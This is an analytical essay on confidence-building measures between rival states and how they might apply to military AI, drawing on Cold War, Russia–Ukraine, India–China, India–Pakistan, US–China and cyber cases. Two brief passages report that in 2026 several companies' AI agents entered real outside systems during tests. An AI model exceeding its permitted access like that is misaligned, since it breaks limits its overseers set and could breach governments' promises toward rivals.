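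A government can punish a captain to show that it did not approve of what he did, but punishing software would mean nothing. It could instead withdraw every vessel that runs the same software, which would be a large enough sacrifice to convince other governments that it disapproved. Otherwise, even a true explanation that the software was at fault might alarm them, because every copy would have the same fault, unlike a captain's bad judgement, which other captains may well not share.

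### The case for expecting control

Horowitz gives several reasons to doubt that AI will weaken command. Militaries want weapons that work, and leaders want to decide when a conflict escalates, so neither has much reason to hand that decision to an unpredictable machine. In the American military, fear that engineers cannot fully validate AI in critical systems is already a major obstacle to adopting it.

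Human crews also make fatal mistakes, especially when they are tired, angry or badly trained. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, its Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Petrov had also doubted his machine, but he was right to, and his doubt prevented a false report. Faster analysis could give people in both situations a few more minutes to compare the machine's output with other evidence instead of acting on a first impression.

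This argument is strongest in peacetime, when armed forces have time to test carefully. CNAS expects militaries to be most tempted to cut testing short just before and during wars, and suggests that similar pressure may have sped up the introduction of poison gas in the First World War. A military may rush out a new system because it thinks its rival is about to field one, and the rival may do the same.

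Horowitz thinks that both the optimists and the pessimists could be right at different times. He describes three periods in the life of a new technology:

- Overtrust: people think the technology works better than it does. They adopt it too readily and miss its errors.
- Undertrust: after disappointments or accidents, people think the technology works worse than it does. They may ignore good warnings or keep using inferior equipment.
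- Calibrated trust: with experience, people's expectations come to match what the technology can do.

His example of undertrust is the American Civil War, when leading Union generals kept their soldiers using familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though faster breech-loaders were ready for use. The delay in switching probably hurt the army's performance.

The sequence is a conceptual model, and Horowitz does not claim that every technology follows it. Accidents can turn an organisation against a technology altogether, and training can help users avoid some of the early overtrust. He adds that slightly too much doubt might be useful in missile warning, where believing a false alarm could be catastrophic. AI may also be harder to get used to than a rifle. A soldier's experience with a rifle stays valid for years, but a software update can change how an AI system fails, and operators may then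 trust the new version because the old one was reliable.

### National rules on human judgment

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Department of Defense directive that dates from 2012. The current version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic testing. It does not prohibit any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense reported when the department released it.

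"Human judgment" can mean several things. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that the Pentagon distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, operator-supervised autonomous weapons and autonomous weapons. The first two roughly match the phrases "human in the loop", where a person selects the targets, and "human on the loop", where a person supervises and can step in. Other writers prefer "meaningful" or "effective" human control. American allies also differ in their wording. The Cove, an Australian Army publication, counts three policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners.

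The Department of Defense directive leaves out some systems that could cause an incident. It excludes unarmed platforms, such as a surveillance drone that might stray across a border, and autonomous cyber capabilities. In 2026, several companies' AI agents entered real outside systems during tests. A government that used such agents could break a promise to stay out of a rival's networks even if no one had ordered the intrusion.

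American policy is also changing. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, how the department would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or restricted commanders' use of their judgement. Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set deadlines for firming up the plan (Vincent, 2026).

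Some senators want to put the existing safeguards into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would require commanders to keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would also bar the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, and require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the text does not specify what human judgment would look like. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS published its article.

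In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the people who interpret warnings before the president hears of them. But the promise does not specify how much time those people should have, or whether they need evidence from a source other than the machine they are checking.

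## Later cases in which one or more conditions failed

In each of the later cases, at least one of the three conditions was weak or missing, so these cases are a better test than the Cold War successes.

### Russia and the Vienna Document

On 26 February 2014 Russia gave notice of a huge exercise that its troops were already starting. The Vienna Document of 2011, the latest version of the European rules, still exempted surprise exercises from advance notice. According to ECFR's *Rehearsals for war*, Russia's defence minister said the exercise covered 150,000 soldiers, while his deputy insisted it involved "no more than 38,000 personnel for just 72 hours". The deputy's figures suited Russia, which would have had to announce the exercise long in advance if it involved more than 40,000 troops and invite observers if it lasted more than 72 hours. In *Statement on Russian Military Exercise*, Baer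 (2014), the American ambassador to the OSCE, asked what the exercise was for and whether observers could come. That same day, soldiers without insignia seized the parliament building in Crimea, which Russia annexed in March.

In spring 2014, Canada, Estonia, Ukraine and the United States all used the procedure for questioning unusual military activity, then asked for meetings. Russia answered some of their questions, said its replies were as detailed as the requests deserved, and did not attend the meetings, as Anthony recounts in *The application of European confidence-building measures and confidence- and security-building measures*. Ukraine invited foreign officers to observe, but armed men kept them out of Crimea. In April, separatists in eastern Ukraine detained a German-led inspection team for eight days. The Ukrainian government had promised access to territory it no longer controlled,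 and the people who controlled it had not signed any agreement to allow inspections.

Russia still admitted some inspectors, receiving 37 visits of various kinds in 2014, but it made heavy use of the exemption for unannounced exercises. NATO (2017) cites a Russian general's report of 24 large ones by November 2014. NATO governments also accused Moscow of splitting big exercises into parts too small to require observers. But Western suspicions were sometimes excessive. Before the Russian–Belarusian exercise Zapad in 2017, Western analysts predicted that up to 100,000 troops would take part, while the official figure was below 13,000. The Arms Control Association reported that Western governments later conceded the official figure was probably closer to the truth.

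The rules faced their hardest test when Russia massed troops around Ukraine in 2021 and early 2022.

| Date | Request | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Ukraine calls a meeting about Russian troops near its border | Russia does not attend |
| May 2021 | Switzerland asks to inspect parts of the Voronezh and Belgorod regions | Russia admits the team |
| January 2022 | Latvia asks to inspect parts of the Bryansk and Smolensk regions | Russia refuses, citing Covid-19 |
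| 9 February 2022 | The Baltic states ask Belarus to explain a joint exercise with Russia | Belarus replies that the exercise is too small to report |
| 11 February 2022 | Ukraine asks Russia to explain its deployments within 48 hours | Russia denies any activity that requires notice, and skips two meetings |

Most of this account comes from Davis's *The Russia–Ukraine War and conventional arms control in Europe*, which reports that Russia missed Ukraine's deadline for a reply. Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum* reports that a Russian spokeswoman said Moscow had replied on 14 February, a day late. By the second meeting, on 18 February, Ukraine counted between 126,500 and 150,000 Russian troops near its border and in Crimea, according to its statement in the OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022).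 That was at least 14 times the 9,000 troops that normally require notice. Russia invaded on 24 February.

Russia's government preferred a successful attack to peace, the one case Schelling's argument about common interest did not cover. It also controlled its army well enough to prepare the invasion while denying it. Inspection rules and disciplined forces are therefore not enough to prevent war when one side has chosen it.

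The rules gave some warning. Russia admitted inspectors in May 2021 but refused them eight months later. That refusal should have made its neighbours more worried, although the pandemic offered an innocent explanation. Skipping a meeting was a weaker warning, because Russia had also done that in April 2021 and then pulled back some of its forces. Davis credits the Vienna Document with drawing attention to the build-up but not with reversing it. Part of that credit belongs to commercial satellite images, which Canada's ambassador relied on when she disputed Moscow's claim that troops were going home.

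Confidence-building measures could also create false confidence. On 14 February 2022, Belarus and Ukraine agreed to let each other's officers observe their exercises. Ten days later, Russian forces attacked Ukraine from Belarusian territory. Graef, in *Enhancing military confidence between NATO and Russia*, described how Western specialists had shifted their attention after 2014 from surprise attack to risky manoeuvres and miscommunication.

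The United States has also withheld information when the use of force was expected. Anthony notes that when Belarus and Russia invoked the same procedure over the Kosovo war in 1999, the United States argued that answering would endanger NATO's operations.

The Vienna Document is still in use among states that have little reason to fear each other. The German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) reports that Russia permanently stopped applying it in March 2022, while many other members still carry out inspections. Western governments no longer send inspectors to Russia or Belarus, according to Graef's *From crisis to strategy* (2025). Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026) reported that in December 2026 Russia's chief delegate to the arms control talks in Vienna questioned whether the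 OSCE should have any role in a future agreement.

### India and China

India and China fought a war over their Himalayan border in 1962 and still disagree about where the Line of Actual Control between their forces runs. Their 1996 agreement banned firearms and explosives within two kilometres of the line, aimed to limit troops near it, and required notice of large exercises. A 2005 protocol set rules for how soldiers should behave when patrols met. Neither agreement provided for inspections like those in Europe, and without an agreed line, inspectors could not have determined who had crossed it.

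Stand-offs between China and India in 2013, 2014 and 2015 ended without deaths. In April 2020, however, China blocked Indian patrols at six points and moved 30,000 to 50,000 troops to the border without the required notice, according to Manoj Joshi in the Centre on Asia and Globalisation's *China-India Brief #264* (2026). He writes that the move surprised India because the two countries' leaders had held friendly informal summits in 2018 and 2019.

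In June 2020, Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan Valley with fists, sticks and rocks. Twenty Indians died, along with four Chinese by Joshi's account and at least five according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Impasse at the LAC* (2023). They were the first deaths in a clash on the India-China border since 1975. Joshi calls the clash "likely inadvertent", and the killing may have gone further than either government wanted. But the movement of tens of thousands of Chinese troops must have been deliberate, so China seems to have broken the notice rule on purpose.

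The firearms rule did much better. Firstpost reported that India's foreign ministry cited the 1996 and 2005 agreements to explain why Indian soldiers had not fired. Liu, in the *South China Morning Post*, also attributed the restraint to the 1996 agreement. This is unusually direct evidence that a CBM affected what soldiers did in a fight. It is not conclusive, because both armies had avoided gunfire on the border for two decades before the rule existed, and both governments had nuclear weapons and good reason to fear escalation. The rule may also have made brawls more common by making it safer to confront a patrol.

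It also weakened afterwards. In September 2020 each side accused the other of firing warning shots, the first reported gunfire there in 45 years. The armies did not begin to separate everywhere until China lifted its last blockades in 2024. Joshi attributes this to India's growing security ties with the United States and Chinese companies' loss of Indian business, not to the border agreements. The two sides still use the channels often. The Hindustan Times' *India-China military commanders’ talks focus on border management, outstanding issues along LAC* (2026) reports that senior commanders met in November 2026 for the second time since September in the eastern sector, amid reported friction.

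### India and Pakistan

In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have kept that agreement through several crises without any inspections. Since 1992 they have exchanged lists of these sites every 1 January. Each side reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list. But a government that hides a site gives up the agreement's protection for it, so an incomplete list does little harm to the other side. The lists therefore need much less checking than a notice that a military exercise is harmless.

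India and Pakistan adopted their other measures after frightening episodes. In the winter of 1986–87, India held a very large military exercise, Brasstacks, near the border. Pakistan moved its forces in response, and both governments feared an attack. In 1991 they agreed to give notice of major exercises and to keep military aircraft away from the border. They already had a hotline between their directors of military operations, and in 2005 they agreed to announce ballistic missile tests at least three days ahead.

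These steps have not stopped the fighting. In February 1999 the two prime ministers met in Lahore and promised further measures against nuclear accidents. Within three months, India discovered that Pakistani troops had occupied heights on its side of the line in Kashmir, near Kargil. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, later said his army had not told him about the plan, while the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, said it had. India could not have told from the documents Sharif signed whether he had made promises for an army he did not control, as his account implies, or had never intended to keep the peace, as Musharraf's does.

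In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. The 2005 agreement did not apply because it covers only planned tests of ballistic missiles. A hotline was available, but Pakistan complained that India had not used it to give immediate warning, and India did not publicly admit the accident until two days later. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody, and Pakistan did not retaliate. India later dismissed three air force officers. In May 2025 the two countries exchanged air, missile and drone strikes for four days. The hotline had not prevented the fighting, but once both sides wanted to stop, a call between their directors of military operations helped to end it.

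### The United States and China at sea and in the air

In January 1998 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on military safety at sea. Unlike the US–Soviet agreement of 1972, their agreement contained no detailed rules for manoeuvres, and it had no emergency procedure. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 110 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. American officials had complained about dangerous interceptions some months earlier, but the talks had not stopped them.

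In 2014 China and the United States signed two memoranda, one on voluntary notice of major military activities and the other on safe behaviour when their ships met. They added an annex on aircraft in 2015. Yet in 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 40 metres of the American destroyer *Decatur* in the South China Sea. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. China disputes such accounts and blames American patrols near its coast.

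The main difficulty between the United States and China is probably that they want different things from encounters between their forces. American ships and aircraft regularly operate close to China, while Chinese forces rarely do the same off the American coast. Rules that make encounters safer also make American patrols easier to continue, and Beijing wants them to stop. It therefore has some reason to keep the patrols risky, as long as it expects to avoid a war. The Soviet navy, by contrast, had its own spy ships to protect in 1972, so it also stood to gain from such rules. Verification and control are probably lesser problems, because each side can observe the other's manoeuvres and China's navy and air force can follow orders.

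The US-Chinese talks have also been less durable than the US-Soviet ones. American and Soviet admirals met months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but China cancelled the maritime safety talks in August 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives. The talks resumed in 2024. A government that cancels meetings in protest will lose them when it most needs to discuss an incident.

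### Cyberspace

The United States disagrees with Russia and China about what needs protecting in cyberspace. American officials usually speak of "cybersecurity", meaning the protection of networks and data. Russia and China prefer "information security", which also covers news and opinions that a government considers threatening. American officials could therefore read a promise not to interfere with another state's information security as a ban on hacking power stations, while Russia and China could read it as a ban on funding a broadcaster too.

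Verification is harder still for cyber weapons. Inspectors can count tanks without disabling them, but if a government reveals the software flaw that its cyber weapon exploits, the other side will repair the flaw and the weapon will stop working. Investigators may need weeks to trace an attack, and the attacker can route it through other countries or imitate someone else's methods. Governments also use contractors and tolerate criminal gangs, so even correctly tracing an attack to a city may not show whether the government ordered it.

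States have nevertheless agreed on modest steps. In 2013 the United States and Russia arranged to use their nuclear risk reduction centres for messages about serious cyber incidents, and the OSCE adopted a first set of voluntary measures, such as naming contact points and sharing national policies. These steps require states to do and reveal little. A government can use them to ask about an attack, but they don't give it reason to believe the answer.

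A narrower promise was followed by a more visible change, at least for a time. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through cyberspace to benefit its companies. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported far fewer successful intrusions by groups based in China. The decline had begun in mid-2014, so the agreement may have confirmed a change that was already under way. FireEye linked the decline to China's military reforms and to American pressure, including criminal charges against five Chinese officers.

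### Better relations as the real cause

The same doubt applies to almost every successful CBM. Marie-France Desjardins made it central to *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* in 1996. She questioned the common belief that small measures are easy to agree on and start a process that improves relations. In her view, governments accept meaningful measures when they already have political reasons to cooperate. Without such reasons, they refuse, or sign something weak and ignore it. Advocates who then credit the measures with the improvement mistake a result for a cause. Overselling CBMs also does harm, since governments can sign them to look cooperative while avoiding their underlying dispute.

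The record could make CBMs look effective even if they had no effect, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 50 pairs of rivals have improving relations and 50 have worsening relations. Ten percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second will have a serious crisis, whether or not they adopt CBMs. If 40 of the improving pairs and 10 of the worsening pairs adopt them, the adopters will have 9 crises (18 percent) and the other pairs will have 21 (42 percent).

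Some historical evidence supports this argument. In his article for the OSCE, Richter concludes that states could strengthen the early European measures only once they broadly agreed on détente. India and China began serious border talks after Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi visited Beijing in 1988, and signed their first border agreement in 1993. They signed the 1996 agreement during a visit that the Stimson Center describes as the culmination of their rapprochement. According to Anthony, Russian officials have long called the Vienna measures "fair weather instruments", and he thinks that experience in the Caucasus, Kosovo and Ukraine tends to support that view.

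Kosaka replies that the Stockholm talks opened in January 1984, at one of the worst moments of the Cold War. Other East–West arms talks had stopped, and governments had settled the terms of the conference days after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. The American and Soviet foreign ministers met in Stockholm, and the Soviet ambassador to Washington later recalled that both were looking for a way out of a dangerous impasse. Bond (2025) likewise stresses in *The Helsinki Final Act at 50* that hostile blocs negotiated the Final Act to regulate their rivalry.

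This shows that rivals can start talks before relations improve. It is weaker evidence that they can reach an agreement, because the Stockholm talks reached one only in September 1986, after Gorbachev had come to power. Governments may also talk for reasons unrelated to fear of war. Graef notes that NATO members wanted arms control talks partly to keep public support for deploying new missiles. Kosaka concedes that a gradual process can fail, and gives the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security forum in Asia, as an example.

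A confidence-building measure adopted when relations are good can still help when they are bad, so why states signed it is a separate question from whether it works later. The useful evidence comes from periods when relations have collapsed. The US–Soviet naval agreement kept working after 1979, and the India–China ban on firearms largely held at Galwan, but the Vienna Document failed in 2022.

Selection can also make CBMs look less effective than they are. India and Pakistan adopted several measures because they had come close to war. Their many later crises do not show that the measures were useless, since there might have been more without them.

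### What the cases can prove

The table gives a rough judgement of each case, including the two best Cold War examples.

| Case | Shared fear | Checking | Control of forces | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm rules, 1987–90 | Yes | Yes | Yes | States largely complied |
| US–Soviet naval agreement, from 1972 | Yes | Partly, by watching ships | Yes | Fewer incidents, and talks outlasted détente |
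| Russia and Ukraine, 2014–22 | No | Rules existed, but Russia evaded and then refused them | Strong in Russia, but not over all fighters in 2014 | Some warning, then invasion |
| India and China, 1996–2020 | Partly | Weak, with no agreed line | Mostly | China broke the notice rule, but neither side used guns at Galwan |
| India and Pakistan, nuclear lists | Yes | None, and little needed | Mostly | Exchange continued through crises |
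| India and Pakistan, wider conflict | Partly | Weak | Doubtful in 1999 | Repeated fighting |
| United States and China, from 1998 | Partly | Partly, by watching encounters | Probably | Dangerous incidents continued |
| Cyberspace, from 2013 | Weak | Very weak | Often doubtful | Channels exist, but attacks continue |

India and Pakistan have exchanged their nuclear lists for decades without any verification, so verification is not necessary for every CBM. The firearms ban shows that a measure can restrain soldiers even when one government breaks other parts of the same agreement. The invasion of Ukraine shows that inspection rules and control of forces are not sufficient, even together.

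It is harder to say whether the three conditions together are sufficient. No case in the table clearly failed with all three present, but only one or two cases had all three. Those involved the Soviet Union and the United States, which also had roughly equal forces and experienced diplomats. Three yes-or-no conditions can combine in eight ways, and most of those combinations have no example here, so counting successes and failures cannot separate the effects of the conditions.

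Shared fear looks like the most important condition, since the measures did badly wherever it was missing. But it is also the easiest to misjudge after the fact, because historians can infer whether both sides feared the same war from whether the agreement worked. Testing the claim requires evidence of what leaders wanted before they knew the outcome, such as records of their private discussions, and China's records from 2020 are still closed.

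## Agreements and proposals on military AI judged by the three conditions

No agreement on military AI has yet been tested by a crisis between the rivals who made it, as the fighting at Galwan tested the ban on firearms, so the agreements can be judged only by comparing their terms with the three conditions. Most existing agreements call for governments to control their own systems better but give rivals no way to check whether they do.

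### Declarations without the main rivals

In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and published a revised version that November. The declaration is not legally binding. States that endorse it promise to review new weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, give each system a well-defined purpose, test it throughout its life, and train operators to guard against automation bias. They also promise safeguards, such as the ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

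Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by late 2024. Most were American allies or partners, and neither China nor Russia had endorsed it, so it mainly covers states that do not expect to fight one another. It also does not provide for inspection. Endorsers promise to keep documentation that their own defence staff can audit, but other governments have no right to see it.

The declaration is strongest on control. A navy that can switch off a faulty drone is less dangerous to its neighbours, but they will be reassured only if they know about the switch and have some reason to believe it works.

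It has no expiry date, but President Trump's June 2026 order to remove barriers to the rapid deployment of autonomous weapons makes its present standing doubtful. The November revision also weakened the original February text by dropping its call for human control over every action critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.

Support has also shrunk at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). In The Hague in 2023, the United States and China both backed a general call to action. About 60 states supported a more detailed "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In February 2026, at the third summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final document, and the United States and China did not. The texts became more specific, which may partly explain why fewer governments signed.

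### The Biden–Xi statement of 2024

After Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, their governments published separate accounts of the meeting; the leaders signed no joint text. According to both accounts, the leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

That wording is narrower than the American promise of 2022, which also covered actions "informing" the decision. If software in a warning centre wrongly identified an attack, and a president with six minutes to decide ordered a launch because of it, both governments could call this compliance because a human had made the decision.

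The promise needs little verification, because each government wants human control over launch for its own reasons. Very few people have authority over nuclear launch, so the control condition is easier to meet here than for most uses of AI. The statement includes no commitment about warning software or about how much time the human should have to decide.

### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

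During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. This time they published nearly identical texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes. The White House wrote "super intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred name for the technology, where China's State Council wrote "AI". The White House promised the next exchange "by November", and the State Council promised it "in November".

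Neither government has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The 1971 accidents agreement did name events, such as an unexplained nuclear detonation, that each side had to report at once. A duty to report also makes silence informative. If both governments had to report any armed system that stopped responding to orders, a government that heard nothing before a collision would have reason to ask why. Under the 2026 terms, silence could mean that the other government didn't think the event justified using the channel.

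Separately, the Chinese and US militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). The memorandum could matter more than the AI channel after a collision at sea, because the officers who direct the ships would be talking to each other. In the preparatory talks, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, worked on the AI channel.

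Trump and Xi do not seem to fear the same thing. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reported that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi stressed that it must develop under human control. But both would want to explain an accident before the other side retaliated, and that is enough for the channel to meet a modest version of the first condition. Opening it requires no verification. The control condition is harder to meet, because a government can explain only what it knows about its own systems and companies.

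### What Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The accounts of what they agreed about AI differ:

| Source | What it reported |
|---|---|
| Trump | The two agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed; he gave no details |
| Bessent | Humans should be involved in military decisions that AI makes |
| Chinese account | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" |
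| Written statements after the talks | No agreement on military decisions |

Trump's remark and the Chinese account come from Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that the agreement Bessent described appeared in no written statement. The Chinese phrase had already appeared in Beijing's account of the September talks, according to Stan's *Always under human control* (2026). The phrase refers to AI in general, so it does not confirm a specific promise about weapons.

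Describing the agreement in the television interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions", then said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first would cover a decision about whether a patrol boat should follow a fishing vessel, and the second probably would not. "Involved" is also a weak word because it could describe an officer who approves each shot or one who switched the system on the day before.

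Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. On the day of the meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that the two leaders still disagreed about international rules. They have another chance to put the understanding in writing in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. Until they do, Bessent's account is evidence that the subject came up and that Washington wanted credit for an agreement, but it contains no instruction for either military to follow.

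### The United Nations talks

Many governments want a treaty on autonomous weapons, which would be arms control and not just a CBM. They have pursued it through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN agreement with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

At the 2026 review conference in Geneva, more than 100 states wanted new law. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Russian objections defeated the proposal on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a report in the *Guardian*. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may have no legal force. The talks will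 continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026).

Russia's veto shows that a proposal can have wide support without rivals sharing a fear. Governments that do not expect to lead in autonomous weapons have good reason to want limits on them, but a government fighting a war with drones may think a limit would hurt it more than the weapons would. Under the consensus rule, any treaty from this forum would at least have Russia's agreement. Willing states could negotiate a stronger treaty elsewhere, but, like the Political Declaration, it would leave out the states whose weapons worry the others most.

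The forum also covers only part of military AI. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) noted in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* that the CCW talks deal with weapons and so exclude many other systems that could affect a conflict, such as software that generates text or images. A language model that advises a general would fall outside the talks, and an unarmed patrol boat probably would too.

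### Rules for autonomous ships and aircraft

In their CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the US–Soviet naval agreement of 1972. States would agree on how uncrewed ships and aircraft should behave near other countries' forces, including how much room they leave and how they signal what they are about to do.

Such rules would have to be more exact than those of 1972. A captain could understand that he must not "embarrass or endanger" another ship, but an engineer would have to turn this into something a program can measure. A fixed distance may not leave enough time to react. Two vessels heading straight for each other, each at 20 knots, close the gap at about 21 metres a second, so a 500-metre limit would leave 24 seconds to avoid a collision. Leaving two minutes would require about 2.5 kilometres.

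An exact rule would also be easy to exploit. If a navy knows that a rival's vessel always turns away at 2.5 kilometres, its ships can herd that vessel out of disputed waters without firing a shot. Negotiators could reduce this problem by forbidding ships to force another vessel to turn, but then someone would have to decide which ship had forced the other to turn.

This proposal nevertheless fits the three conditions better than any other. Two navies that operate uncrewed vessels would both want to avoid accidental fights, and each could observe how the other's vessels behave without seeing their code. Control might even be easier than in 1972, when an admiral had to persuade hundreds of captains, because a navy that accepts a complaint can correct every uncrewed vessel with one software update. The first condition is the doubtful one for the United States and China, because they disagree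 over American patrols near the Chinese coast.

Such an agreement would also need regular revision. CNAS notes that governments in the late nineteenth century correctly foresaw dangers from air-delivered weapons and poison gas, but often wrote rules that did not fit the forms these weapons later took.

A smaller step would be to mark autonomous vessels with a light or radio signal that shows whether a person is steering. Captains of nearby ships would then know whether anyone could answer a radio call. Painted markings would not be enough, because a vessel may switch from remote control to its own software the moment it loses its link. A navy might not want to reveal that switch, since doing so would show an enemy when jamming had worked. It could also send a false signal to make an empty vessel seem crewed, because a rival may hesitate to sink a ship that might have sailors aboard.

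States could also keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, such as a crowded strait or a strip on either side of a border. Radar can show that a vessel has entered the area, but not whether software or a distant pilot is steering it, so a ban on all uncrewed vessels would be much easier to check. In disputed waters, the parties could define the area by coordinates and state that it does not affect their claims. This would avoid the problem India and China have with rules tied to a line they cannot agree on. A vessel that relies on satellite navigation could still stray into a closed area if somebody jammed its signal or fed it a false position.

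### Nuclear platforms and the Vienna Document

Another CNAS proposal would ban uncrewed platforms that launch nuclear weapons, such as crewless bombers or submarines. Missiles have no crew either, so the ban would have to distinguish the vehicle that carries a weapon from the weapon itself. If a crewless bomber lost its communications link, nobody could recover or disarm the nuclear weapon it carried, and its own government would have almost as much reason to worry as its rival.

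Satellites can detect a new type of bomber but cannot easily show whether it carries nuclear or conventional bombs. Inspectors might have to look for wiring or storage that only nuclear weapons need. The ban would strengthen control, because a crew can refuse a mistaken order or turn back. It is weaker on shared fear, because the two sides would not give up the same amount. The United States already prefers crewed nuclear bombers and would lose little, while Russia would have to either give up its Poseidon underwater drone or argue that it is a torpedo and therefore exempt. Exempting Poseidon would legalise the weapon that most worries the ban's supporters.

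States could also disclose military AI through the Vienna Document, under which they already exchange yearly data on their forces and must demonstrate new types of major equipment to one another. They could add a line to the yearly data for each type of equipment that uses AI to navigate or choose targets, with a short description of what a person must approve. A visiting officer could confirm that the equipment exists and ask its operators how they use it, but could not confirm that the description of its software is true.

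For now the notices would mostly inform states that already trust one another, because Russia no longer applies the document and China has never been a member of the OSCE. Those states could still work out what a useful notice contains, which would make it easier to offer the same form to Russia or China later.

### The six measures of 2023 and the role of companies

In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research group at the University of California, brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss CBMs for foundation models. These are models that developers train on vast amounts of data and can adapt to many tasks. The participants, whose proceedings Shoker and Reddie led, settled on six measures:

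- Crisis hotlines.
- Sharing information about incidents.
- Model and system cards, in which developers describe what a system can do and where it fails.
- Content provenance and watermarks, which help people tell where an image, recording or text came from.
- Joint red teaming, and table-top exercises in which participants talk through an invented crisis.
- Sharing datasets and evaluations, so that different developers can run the same tests.

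Shoker and colleagues considered some of the measures more feasible than others. Incident reports and system cards are useful only if they are candid, and a rival would struggle to tell whether they are. Watermarks have a similar weakness, because someone spreading a forgery will not mark it as one. They work better when a government signs its genuine footage so that others can recognise it. Shared evaluations need the least trust, because each side can run the test on its own systems and keep the results private.

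Private developers have to take part because they own most foundation models. In 1972 a navy owned its ships, employed its captains and could investigate a collision by itself. An armed force that uses a commercial model may not know why the model gave a particular answer, or that another customer has seen the same fault, but the company is more likely to know. Companies can also cause incidents, as the escaped test models of 2026 showed, so a president's promise to stay out of a rival's networks now depends partly on companies' test procedures.

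Involving companies weakens control in other ways. A company may hide a fault because it fears lawsuits or losing a contract. A rival government may not believe that an American or Chinese company speaks independently of its own government. And once a developer has released a model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot see how an army uses its copy or switch that copy off. Companies also helped write the list, since OpenAI co-hosted the workshop and staff from Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face took part. That may be why they chose measures that companies can adopt voluntarily.

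### An autonomous vessel rams a ship

Suppose an uncrewed patrol vessel rams a rival's coastguard cutter in waters that both countries claim, and two sailors drown. The vessel had lost its satellite link 11 minutes earlier, and its software miscalculated the cutter's turn. The cutter's captain does not know that nobody ordered the collision.

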